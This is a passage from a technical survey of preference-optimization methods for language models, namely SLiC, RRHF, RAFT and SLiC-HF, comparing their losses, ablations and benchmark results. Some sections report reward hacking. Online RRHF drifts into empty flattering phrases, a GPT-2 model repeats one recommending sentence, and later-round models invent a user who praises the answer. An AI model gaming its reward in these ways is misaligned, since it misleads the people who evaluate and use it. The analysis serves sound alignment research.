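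The effect was probably milder in the SLiC experiments. The reference summaries average about 50 words on CNN/DailyMail and 21 or 22 on the other summarization datasets, and candidates for the same input probably stay close to those lengths. Chat answers can run from one word to several pages. Rejection sampling optimization later addressed the effect by measuring each likelihood relative to a reference model before applying the hinge.

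### Which parts of the recipe matter

Zhao and colleagues varied one component at a time on PEGASUS-Large, which has about 500 million non-embedding parameters. They used CNN/DailyMail, XSum, RedditTIFU (Reddit stories summarized by their posters) and SAMSum (chat dialogues summarized by linguists). Their overall score is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, averaged over the four datasets. (ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.) The gains below are relative to the fine-tuned model, whose overall score works out to about 32.2.

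| Component | Option | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | ROUGE | 3.26% |
| | decoder hidden states | 3.20% |
| | token embeddings | 1.64% |
| Calibration loss | rank | 4.27% |
| | margin | 3.63% |
| | list rank | 3.49% |
| | expected reward | 3.47% |
| Regularizer | none | 3.48% |
| | cross-entropy | 4.06% |
| | KL | 4.09% |
| Candidates | beam search | 3.70% |
| | nucleus sampling | 3.51% |
| | diverse beam search | 3.26% |
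| Starting checkpoint | highest ROUGE | 3.96% |
| | lowest perplexity | 4.93% |

Other settings differ between the groups, so the percentages are comparable only within a group. For instance, rank loss with cross-entropy gains 4.27 percent in one group and 4.06 percent in another.

Ranking candidates by how closely their hidden states matched the reference's raised ROUGE scores almost as much as ranking them by ROUGE itself. The improvement therefore can't come only from training on the evaluation metric, though both measures compare candidates with the same reference. Ranking by token embeddings, which are the same for a token in every context, gave about half the gain.

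All four losses clearly beat fine-tuning alone. The simple pairwise rank loss beat the listwise version of the same hinge by about a quarter of a point in the overall score, but the table gives no error ranges, and rank loss had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four on RedditTIFU. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the differences between them. That holds for the pairwise losses, but the two list losses differ by only 0.02 percentage points. Pairwise rank loss's small lead still gave later researchers a reason to prefer pairs, which also need less memory during training than whole lists.

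About 85 percent of the gain remained without any regularizer. This is surprising, since BRIO stopped producing usable text when trained on its ranking loss alone. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. In their comparison of regularizers, the RedditTIFU scores for KL and for no regularizer are identical to two decimals in all three metrics, which suggests a copying error.

The choice of starting checkpoint affected the result more than the choice of loss. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of held-out reference texts are under a model. Starting from the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity, rather than the one with the best ROUGE, added almost one percentage point, with most of the gain on CNN/DailyMail.

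### Beam size, length normalization and repetition

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether calibration made the usual decoding fixes unnecessary. They tested beam size with the expected reward loss, not the rank loss they went on to recommend. The table compares ROUGE-1 for the fine-tuned model with length normalization and the calibrated model without it, using 1, 5 and 20 beams.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned: 1, 5, 20 beams | Calibrated: 1, 5, 20 beams |
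|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 45.11, 44.78, 44.33 | 45.72, 46.72, 46.90 |
| XSum | 46.18, 47.26, 47.13 | 46.71, 47.88, 47.83 |
| RedditTIFU | 27.78, 26.88, 24.10 | 30.00, 30.25, 30.02 |
| SAMSum | 52.86, 53.47, 53.74 | 54.24, 54.78, 54.74 |

After calibration, wide beams no longer reduced quality. The change was clearest on RedditTIFU, where the fine-tuned model had lost 3.7 points with wide beams. Zhao and colleagues describe the calibrated model's quality as rising steadily with the number of candidates, but its ROUGE-1 score mostly levels off after five beams and declines slightly on three datasets.

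They repeated the test with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones, and kept the sample with the highest likelihood. This is best-of-n sampling with the model's own likelihood as the reward. On RedditTIFU, increasing the number of samples from 1 to 20 lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 from 25.33 to 21.87 but raised the score of a model calibrated on sampled candidates from 29.85 to 31.04.

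Turning off length normalization lowered the fine-tuned model's overall score by 5.15 percent and its ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail by 5.4 points. The calibrated model's gain over the baseline was 3.31 percent without normalization and 3.42 percent with it. The worked example suggests that normalization matters less after calibration because a loss on raw likelihoods already trains the model to give good long outputs higher likelihoods than bad short ones, leaving little for a length correction to fix.

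Zhao and colleagues measured repetition by counting the outputs in which a word or phrase occurs twice in a row. They did not compare results with and without repetition blocking. On RedditTIFU, the share of such outputs fell from 0.90 percent to 0.03 percent, below the 0.09 percent in the references. The validation set has about 4,000 examples, so this is a drop from roughly 36 outputs to one. The other datasets started with even fewer repetitions, so the evidence for abandoning repetition blocking is weak.

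### Scaling from 50 million to 2 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues calibrated PEGASUS models of four sizes, again with the expected reward loss. These are the ROUGE-1 scores with five beams, before and after calibration:

| Parameters | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | RedditTIFU | SAMSum | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 42.92 → 45.12 | 41.87 → 42.88 | 24.41 → 27.49 | 50.52 → 51.53 | 1.8 |
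| 200M | 44.08 → 46.18 | 45.65 → 46.04 | 26.61 → 28.51 | 52.48 → 53.79 | 1.4 |
| 500M | 44.78 → 46.55 | 47.26 → 47.88 | 26.85 → 29.83 | 53.94 → 54.61 | 1.5 |
| 2B | 45.40 → 47.08 | 48.94 → 49.56 | 27.86 → 30.65 | 53.98 → 55.46 | 1.6 |

The average gain barely changes with size, although on CNN/DailyMail it shrinks at every step.

Because calibrated models can use wider beams without losing quality, a developer can also spend compute on more candidates instead of more parameters. The encoder reads the input once however many candidates the decoder writes, so the cost of one answer is roughly

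$$C = C_{\mathrm{enc}}\, n_{\mathrm{in}} + C_{\mathrm{dec}}\, n_{\mathrm{out}}\, m$$

where the C terms are the compute per token in each half of the model, the n terms are the lengths of input and output, and m is the number of candidates. Extra candidates are cheap on CNN/DailyMail, where an article of about 700 words has a summary of about 50. There the calibrated 200M model with ten beams scored 46.26, while the uncalibrated 2B model reached 45.52 at best, with a single beam. By this formula the smaller model needs roughly a sixth of the compute. XSum shows the limit of the exchange. The uncalibrated 2B model scored 48.66 with only two beams, and the calibrated 500M model never rose above 48.06.

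For the final results, Zhao and colleagues combined the rank loss, the KL regularizer, beam search candidates and the low-perplexity checkpoint on the 2B model. This combination improved on fine-tuning in all eight tasks, but the gains varied widely. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum. BRIO had already reached 47.78 on CNN/DailyMail with a model about a fifth the size. SLiC compares better with earlier work on other tasks, such as XSum, where it matched the ROUGE-2 score of a model with 268 billion parameters.

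### One reference as the standard, and later evidence

SLiC measures an output's quality by its similarity to a single reference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes good references, which are not always available. XSum references sometimes contain information missing from the article, so training toward them can teach a model to add unsupported facts. Hidden-state similarity does not prevent this, and the evaluation would not reveal it because it relies on ROUGE and includes no human ratings. A single reference is an even poorer standard for requests with many good answers, such as requests for advice or a story. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with human preferences.

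The SLiC experiments also covered only encoder-decoder models of up to 2 billion parameters, each with one narrow task. The underlying problem persists in larger general-purpose models. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared sequence probability with correctness for Qwen and OLMo models of up to 8 billion parameters, on benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and medicine. More probable answers were often more likely to be correct when compared across prompts in a dataset, but probability was a poor guide to correctness among responses to the same prompt. SLiC's calibration losses also compare responses to the same prompt, but these results don't show how much SLiC would improve correctness.

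In translation, a method closely related to SLiC has worked on larger models. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to maximize the Pearson correlation between the log-likelihoods of several translations and their scores from a quality metric. Correlation does not constrain the absolute level of the likelihoods, so they added a fine-tuning term on the best translation. Length can also distort their objective because it uses raw log-likelihoods. In the four-response example, the correlation with the labels is −0.85 for raw log-likelihoods and +0.84 for length-normalized scores.

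With about 2,000 English source sentences per language pair and 16 candidate translations of each, the method beat contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO without a reference model. Across German, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and French, it led on XCOMET, a neural translation metric, by 2.0 to 2.4 points with the 13B model and by 0.1 to 1.4 points with the 7B model. The correlation loss uses every candidate and its numerical score, the kind of information that did not help in the SLiC ablation. The two results do not directly conflict, however, because Wu and colleagues compared their loss with CPO rather than with SLiC's rank loss.

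## Ranking responses by reward: RRHF, April 2023

In April 2023, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University introduced RRHF ("rank responses to align human feedback"), which replaces SLiC's single reference with a reward model trained on human preferences. Otherwise, like BRIO, it trains the policy until its length-normalized scores for the candidate responses follow the order of their rewards.

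The policy can score text it did not generate, so one list can combine the starting model's outputs, ChatGPT's answers, and good and bad responses written by people. The reward model can score all of them before training begins.

### The loss

With r_i for the reward of response y_i and p_i for its length-normalized score, the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{best},t} \mid x, y_{\mathrm{best},<t})$$

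$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}$$

The ranking term sums, over all pairs, the amount by which the worse response outscores the better one. Yuan and colleagues dropped BRIO's margin because tuning it took too long and they got good results without it. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the response with the highest reward. The two terms have equal weight, and multiplying the ranking term by 10 or 100, as BRIO does, gave worse results.

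In the four-response example, with the labels as rewards, only one pair is out of order. B scores −1.0 and A scores −1.1, so the ranking loss is 0.10. The fine-tuning term is the negative log-likelihood of A, which is 55. If an implementation averages over tokens instead of summing, this term is 1.10.

The choice matters more than these values suggest, because training depends on the gradients. A's score is an average over 50 tokens, so the ranking loss pushes up each token's log-probability with a weight of 1/50. The summed fine-tuning term does so with a weight of 1, fifty times as much. If the fine-tuning term is averaged instead, the two weights are equal. The formula in the paper sums over tokens, but common training software averages by default, so two implementations of RRHF can weight ranking and imitation very differently.

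The ranking loss also lowers the probabilities of B's 20 tokens, each with a weight of 0.05. It stops once A's score equals B's. If B's score stayed the same, this would happen when A's average token probability rose from 33 to 37 percent. After that, RRHF only fine-tunes on A. Because the ranking loss has no margin, a tie counts as correct, so a policy that gave all four responses the same score would have a ranking loss of zero.

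### Results on Anthropic's dialogue data

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which each dialogue has one response people preferred and one they rejected. Most prompts had six candidate responses, four generated by the starting model and the two from the dataset. The team ranked the candidates with a publicly available reward model trained on the same dataset.

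They trained three models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Alpaca-sft, a version of Alpaca that they had fine-tuned further on the preferred HH responses. The table gives the average reward on test prompts, where values closer to zero are better. The preferred responses in the dataset score −1.24.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF, diverse beam search | RRHF, ordinary beam search |
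|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 | −1.27 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.02 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 | −1.14 |

RRHF did clearly better than PPO when training started from LLaMA, and slightly better when it started from Alpaca-sft. The two methods performed almost equally well from Alpaca, the strongest starting point. The PPO runs mostly used settings that an open-source library had published for a different 6-billion-parameter model, so careful tuning might have improved their results. RRHF also needed little compute. Generating the candidate responses took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took another four to six.

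The reward model that ranked the training candidates also scored the final responses. This is reasonably fair to PPO, which trained on the same rewards, but a higher score doesn't establish that people would like the responses more. The reward model scored the human-preferred response higher in only 68.5 percent of test pairs.

Human judges compared 100 pairs of responses for each matchup. RRHF won 60, tied 32 and lost 8 against the preferred responses in the dataset, a clear improvement. Against PPO it won 28, tied 52 and lost 20. If the two methods were equally good, the 48 decided pairs would split at least this unevenly about 30 percent of the time, so the result supports only rough parity with PPO. The judgments were also noisy. On a shared set of 30 pairs, two annotators agreed 57.7 percent of the time on average.

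Yuan and colleagues tested the ranking loss by removing it and fine-tuning Alpaca on the best candidate alone. With candidates from ordinary beam search, this raised the reward from −1.18 to −1.14, while full RRHF raised it to −1.03. Ranking therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, although this was a single comparison on one model.

RRHF training also made the policy's likelihoods agree more often with human preferences. Alpaca gave the preferred response in HH test pairs a higher length-normalized score 45.1 percent of the time, worse than chance, and PPO barely changed this, at 46.0 percent. RRHF raised it to 61.8 percent. RRHF was trained on this kind of pair, because its training lists included the two dataset responses for each prompt, while PPO was not.

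### Training without a reference model

RRHF has no KL penalty and therefore needs no reference model. Instead, its fine-tuning term and fixed candidates limit how far the policy moves. The fine-tuning term keeps raising the likelihood of a complete, good response. A policy trained on its own fresh samples can generate text that the reward model overrates, and then learn to produce more of it. RRHF never rewards the policy for such new text because the candidates are fixed.

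An online variant of RRHF shows how much the fixed list of candidates matters. When Yuan and colleagues had Alpaca generate new candidates every 32 training steps, its reward rose to 0.34, far above any other result, but its perplexity under GPT-2 rose from about 14 to 64. The model had learned to answer with friendly, empty phrases, thanking the user and offering more help. With a small KL penalty added to the reward, the online variant reached a higher reward than PPO or ordinary RRHF (−0.86, with a perplexity of 20), but it needed the reference model that RRHF was meant to avoid.

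Perplexity doesn't always reveal this kind of failure. In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. Without a KL penalty, the online variant got a nearly perfect reward of 0.99, and its perplexity was no worse than that of the other RRHF models. It earned that reward by adding the same sentence recommending the film to different reviews.

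Lowering the probability of the worse responses can cause a different kind of damage, even when the candidates are fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, applied RRHF to ranked solutions of grade-school math problems. They measured how often LLaMA-7B solved a test problem and how often it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

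| Training | Problems solved | Correct solution scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| RRHF | 7.5% | 87.4% |
| RRHF without pushing scores down | 25.5% | 79.9% |

RRHF made the model much better at ranking solutions but much worse at writing them. Wang and colleagues argue that even the worse candidates are mostly reasonable text, since a competent model wrote them, and that lowering their likelihood damages the model's general ability. They block the gradient through the lower-ranked response, so the loss can correct an order only by raising the likelihood of the better one. In the four-response example, it would raise A's likelihood and leave B's alone.

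Small errors may matter less in HH dialogues, because a chat response can still be good with a slightly odd phrase, while one wrong step spoils a calculation. But fine-tuning on only the best solutions reached 25.1 percent in the same experiments, within the margin of error of the repaired RRHF, so even after the repair, ranking added little beyond imitation for this model.

The damage also depends on the quality of the labels. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on problems it already solved reliably, using a version of RRHF that gives more weight to pairs with a larger reward gap. Accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 67.8 to 70.3 percent when a stronger model judged the quality of the solutions, but fell to 55.4 percent when the model judged its own. These self-judgments tended to disagree with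 the stronger model's, and Hiss and colleagues suggest that DPO was harmed less by them because it implicitly limits how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

### Wombat: learning from other models

Yuan and colleagues also used RRHF to train a general chatbot called Wombat. They took 52,000 instructions from Alpaca's training data and collected five responses to each, two from ChatGPT and one each from LLaMA, Alpaca and OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-003. ChatGPT then graded every response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four grades was the reward. About 46,000 instructions had usable grades. Training started from Alpaca and took four hours on eight GPUs. The team published the 7B weights on Hugging Face as differences from LLaMA's.

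On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567. It also beat a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses, by 612 to 574. The second comparison is more informative because both models learned from ChatGPT's writing, so Wombat's lead of about half a point per question suggests that seeing worse responses helped. Wombat lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to weaker logical reasoning. ChatGPT graded the responses, including its own, so the scores may be biased.

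### Does RRHF learn best-of-n?

Yuan and colleagues noticed that a trained model's average reward came close to the average reward of the best candidate in each training list. They concluded that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling. Their results for Alpaca make it possible to check this:

| Candidates | Average candidate | Average best candidate | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
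| Alpaca only, diverse beams | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Ordinary beams and dataset | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Diverse beams and dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

In the first four rows, the trained model's reward is within 0.07 of the best candidates' average. This holds even when the candidates are worse than Alpaca's own responses. Training on the dataset's responses alone lowered Alpaca's reward from −1.18 to −1.31. In the second and third rounds, where the previous round's model generates the new candidates, the gap grows to 0.19 and then 0.29. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, because the models had begun to add an imaginary user who praised the answer, and Yuan and colleagues cut these additions from the test responses but not from the training candidates.

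The policy can differ from a best-of-n policy even if their average rewards are similar. Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as probable, because the response must appear among the n samples to be chosen. With n = 4, the log-likelihood of response A in the example could rise by at most log 4, or about 1.4, from −55 to −53.6. If only A's log-likelihood changes, it must rise by 5 to match B's, which makes A about 150 times as probable. The fine-tuning term would raise it further.

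Later methods imitate best-of-n sampling more directly. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train the policy to match the whole distribution of best-of-n responses, while RRHF has only one winner per prompt and no such target. The simplest approach is to fine-tune on the winners, but *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found that this used data inefficiently and barely improved on the starting model. The RRHF ablation is consistent with that finding, since without the ranking loss Alpaca's reward stayed well below −1.00, the average for its best candidates. "Best-of-n" therefore fairly describes the reward RRHF reached in its first round, but not what its loss optimizes.

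### RAFT: fine-tuning on the best response alone

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, drops the ranking loss and generates new candidates in every round. The current model writes K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selects the best response to each prompt, and the current model trains on the selected responses for two epochs. The other K − 1 responses are discarded, so RAFT never explicitly trains the model to make a response less likely.

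Dong and colleagues also used LLaMA-7B and the HH data, but with a different reward model, so their rewards are on a different scale from RRHF's. Fine-tuning on preferred responses gave a reward of 0.77, PPO gave 2.08, and RAFT with K = 32 gave 2.29. In 100 human comparisons, RAFT won 66 and lost 14 against PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1, but won 44 and lost 32 when the coefficient was 0.05. Changing a single PPO setting can therefore shrink a lead over PPO considerably, which is also a reason for caution about RRHF's comparison with PPO.

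RAFT explicitly imitates best-of-n sampling but did not fully match its rewards. At the start of training, picking the best of 8 samples from the fine-tuned model gave an average reward of 2.48, and picking the best of 32 gave 3.43. After many rounds, the corresponding RAFT models scored 2.14 and 2.29.

Unlike online RRHF, RAFT remained fluent without a KL penalty. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.1 lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and left perplexity almost unchanged. RAFT may have remained fluent because its loss does not explicitly push down the probability of any response, although the two experiments also used different reward models and generated candidates differently.

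RAFT has since become a baseline for training models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found it competitive with PPO and GRPO, and attributed most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts for which every response was wrong. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reported a less favorable result for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a close relative of RAFT. In a controlled test with a 4-billion-parameter model on a synthetic counting task, GRPO led by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the prompts. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning for three rounds closed only about 30 percent of the largest gap.

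## SLiC with human preferences (SLiC-HF), May 2023

In May 2023, the month in which DPO appeared, Zhao and colleagues at Google introduced SLiC-HF (for "human feedback"), which changed how SLiC decides which of two summaries is better, replacing similarity to the reference with human preference. A model that learns to imitate references is unlikely to surpass them. This is a limitation on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts in which the writers' own short summaries serve as references, because earlier studies had found that people preferred summaries from RLHF models to such references.

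### The loss

SLiC-HF keeps two of the simplest parts of SLiC, the pairwise rank loss and the cross-entropy regularizer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

The first term of the loss requires the raw log-likelihood of the preferred summary y_w to exceed that of the rejected summary y_l by a margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The second term, with weight λ, is ordinary fine-tuning on a target text, which can be the human-written reference or the best of the model's own candidates. This term doesn't need a second copy of the weights, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF.

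The regularizer may contribute little. In their later work on rejection sampling, Liu and colleagues varied its weight λ from 0 to 500, and the model's win rate against the references stayed between 67.3 and 67.8 percent, as judged by a separate language model.

### Where the pairs come from

The "direct" route trains on human-labeled pairs unchanged. For TL;DR, Zhao and colleagues used about 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had collected for their 2020 work on RLHF. Several other models had written the summaries, so the policy learns from texts that it might never produce. Direct training is almost as simple as fine-tuning, since it needs neither sampling nor a reward model.

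In the "sample-rank" route, the SFT model generates m candidates, usually eight, for each post in the fine-tuning set, and a judge model trained on the human comparisons selects the better ones. The policy learns from text similar to its own output, but any mistakes the judge makes also enter the training data.

Zhao and colleagues trained a pointwise reward model and a pairwise ranking model, both from the 11-billion-parameter T5, Google's encoder-decoder model. The reward model takes a post with one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad". Its training data labels the preferred summary in each pair "Good" and the rejected one "Bad", and the probability of "Good" later serves as the score. These labels lose information because a decent summary that narrowly lost to an excellent one is labeled "Bad". The ranking model takes the post with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B", the same task the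 human labelers had. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model chose the preferred summary 73.23 percent of the time and the reward model 71.34 percent. Smaller T5 models did not train reliably for this purpose.

### The tournament

The pairwise ranking model gives no score to sort by, so Zhao and colleagues run a knockout tournament. With four candidates, the model compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then compares the two winners. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so m candidates yield m − 1 training pairs, one per comparison. Eight candidates yield 7 of the 28 possible pairs.

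In the four-response example, suppose A meets B and C meets D in the first round. A and C advance, and A wins the final. The rank losses are the same as in the original SLiC example: 36 for A over B, 16 for C over D and 26 for A over C, for a total of 78. The gradient raises A with a weight of 2 and lowers B and D with a weight of 1 each, while C's win and loss cancel. If A is also the target text, the regularizer raises it further. B and C never meet, so the loss has no term for that pair.

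Later rounds compare stronger candidates, which biases the training pairs toward high rewards. Liu and colleagues compared full tournaments with first-round pairs alone, using the DPO loss, and found that the later rounds helped only when there were many candidates. With eight candidates, the win rates were practically equal, at 68.57 and 68.51 percent. With 64, the full tournament's win rate was 71.08 percent, compared with 68.84 percent for first-round pairs alone.

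### Results on Reddit TL;DR

The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The main automatic measure was how often the 11B ranking model ranked the policy's summary above the human reference.

| Training | Average words | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 27.1 | 50% |
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More fine-tuning, on preferred summaries from the human data | 31.2 | 51.65% |
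| More fine-tuning, on the best of 8 candidates by ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank by reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank by ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The SLiC-HF rows use the references as target texts. Using the best candidate as the target instead changed the win rate by at most about one point, so sample-rank also works for prompts without a reference.

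Fine-tuning on the best candidates scored about 20 points lower than sample-rank, with the same sampling settings and judge. This suggests that learning from the rejected candidates matters a lot, but the SLiC-HF summaries were also about ten words longer, which may explain part of the gap.

The difference between direct and sample-rank is harder to interpret. Sample-rank beat direct training when the ranking model chose the pairs, but that same model also graded the results. When the reward model chose the pairs instead, sample-rank did no better.

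Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF to fine-tuning. For 100 posts, three crowd workers each compared four summaries: the reference and the outputs of the SFT model, the model fine-tuned on best candidates, and SLiC-HF with sample-rank. They chose SLiC-HF 73 percent of the time, the reference 13 percent, and the other two 5 percent each. SLiC-HF's average quality rating was 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the model fine-tuned on best candidates. It kept its advantage when Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the reference. Raters judged SLiC-HF's summaries factual slightly more often, at 96.6 percent versus 94.9 percent for both fine-tuned models, but that is a difference of only about five judgments in this sample.

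### The comparison with PPO

Zhao and colleagues considered PPO difficult to implement and tune correctly, so instead of running it they used the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released from a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. They asked raters to choose between these summaries and SLiC-HF's.

| T5 model, 770M | OpenAI model, 6B | Raters' choice | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
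| SFT | SFT | 56% to 44% | 23.7 and 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF, 11B reward model | PPO, 6B reward model | 56% to 44% | 38.4 and 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF, 11B ranking model | PPO, 6B reward model | 66% to 34% | 36.9 and 33.0 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. It is impressive for a policy about an eighth the size, but SLiC-HF also wrote longer summaries, and the two systems had similar win rates at similar lengths. The reward-model version beat PPO by the same margin as the T5 SFT model had beaten OpenAI's SFT model, so this comparison gives no evidence that the SLiC-HF loss itself was better than PPO.

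The pairwise judge may explain the rest of the lead. PPO needs a score for each response, so developers must convert pairwise judgments into pointwise rewards, which adds noise. Zhao and colleagues suspect that SLiC-HF benefits from avoiding this noise. But the two systems also differed in architecture, pretraining and judge size. The tests support the abstract's claim that SLiC-HF is competitive with one PPO model from 2020.

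### Why summaries kept growing under direct training

During direct training, the calibration loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, so a method that was meant to work without a ranking model still relied on one to decide when to stop. Sample-rank also made summaries longer, from about 24 to 38 words, but it converged reliably.

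Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the human-labeled pairs, which other models generated. This is plausible because the loss depends only on the likelihoods of the two given summaries and the target text, not on what the policy currently generates. Even if the policy would hardly ever generate either summary, training can still widen the gap between their likelihoods, for instance by making an early ending less probable. That change also lengthens the policy's own summaries, which don't enter the loss. Pairs from the SFT model at least resemble the policy's own output at the start of training.

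SLiC-HF also has the same length effect as SLiC because it uses raw log-likelihoods. The hinge stays active mainly when the better summary is longer. In the four-response example, B over C is the only one of the six pairs with zero loss and the only one in which the better response is shorter. Training could therefore make a model write longer summaries even if the dataset favors neither longer nor shorter ones.

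Yet dividing by a reference model's probability, as DPO does, doesn't prevent the problem. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that preferred summaries in the TL;DR comparisons were only about 8 percent longer than rejected ones on average. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons with DPO still wrote summaries about twice as long as those in the data. Park and colleagues also attribute this to the model extrapolating beyond its training texts.

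Liu and colleagues later repeated both SLiC-HF routes with a margin of 20, omitting the regularizer and the full tournament. They used the ranking model and PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model that was not involved in training, to measure win rates against the reference responses.

| Dataset | Pairs | Ranking model | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | direct | 86.92% | 60.54% |
| | sample-rank | 90.15% | 67.34% |
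| Anthropic HH, helpfulness | direct | 35.95% | 15.69% |
| | sample-rank | 80.82% | 30.66% |

The ranking model scored both direct training and sample-rank much higher than PaLM 2-L did, which is a reason to distrust the high win rates in the original TL;DR results. On dialogue, direct training did much worse than sample-rank by both measures.

Liu and colleagues trained models with a version of the hinge loss that measures likelihoods relative to the SFT model, then had people rate the outputs. On dialogue, sample-rank got the higher average quality rating (3.56 to 3.33), but on TL;DR direct training did (3.80 to 3.68), so pairs from other models are not always worse. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) argues that the better source depends on the stage of alignment, and extends this conclusion from DPO to SLiC-HF. Still, the length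 growth shows that a falling loss on pairs from other models isn't evidence that the policy's own writing is improving.

### Model size, candidates and compute

Using a larger policy helped much more than sampling more candidates. Going from 770 million to 11 billion parameters raised sample-rank's win rate, as judged by the ranker, from 86.21 to 96.10 percent, while the average length fell by a word. Before SLiC-HF, the 11B model had scored 62.34 percent, well below the calibrated small model. Sampling 64 candidates instead of 8 with the small model gave only 86.41 percent. The ranker's scores may understate the benefit of more candidates, since in the tournament experiment by Liu and colleagues the same increase added 2.5 points according to PaLM 2-L but only 0.5 according to the ranker.

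Zhao and colleagues also compared the resources that PPO and SLiC-HF need. If the policy has p parameters, PPO's four models have 4p in total in the setup of Stiennon and colleagues, and each step updates 2p. SLiC-HF holds and updates only p. PPO and sample-rank each sample roughly a million summaries, but PPO has to generate them in batches of 512 and wait for an update after each batch. In sample-rank, the SFT model can generate all the summaries in parallel before training, encoding each post only once for its eight candidates. Direct training requires no sampling.

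These figures come from counting parameters and samples, not from measured running times. They also exclude the memory for the ranking model, which runs before policy training starts. The ranking model is about 14 times as large as a 770M policy, so the memory savings apply to the training loop and not to the whole project.

### What "SLiC" means in later work

Lambert calls SLiC-HF the first modern direct alignment algorithm, a method that trains on preferences without reinforcement learning, but notes that it "did not catch on". Later work often uses the name for a different loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents SLiC-HF as the "hinge" option of the DPO trainer in TRL, a widely used training library. This option applies the hinge to implicit rewards, so it needs a reference model, which the 2023 loss does not need. For A over D in the four-response example, the 2023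 loss is 41, while the later loss, with β = 0.1 and a margin of 1, is zero. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) likewise describes SLiC as a hinge on normalized log-likelihoods.

Results for "SLiC" from 2024 onward may therefore be weak evidence about the original method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), the later version performed much like DPO on TL;DR, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained with either method improved at first, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the 6.9B models often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy in ranking preference pairs predicted which checkpoints wrote the best summaries.

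Some later work also changed the sampling. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) tested an online form of SLiC, in which a trained preference model labels pairs during training instead of once beforehand.

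## Learning from a full ranking: Plackett–Luce losses and PRO, mid-2023

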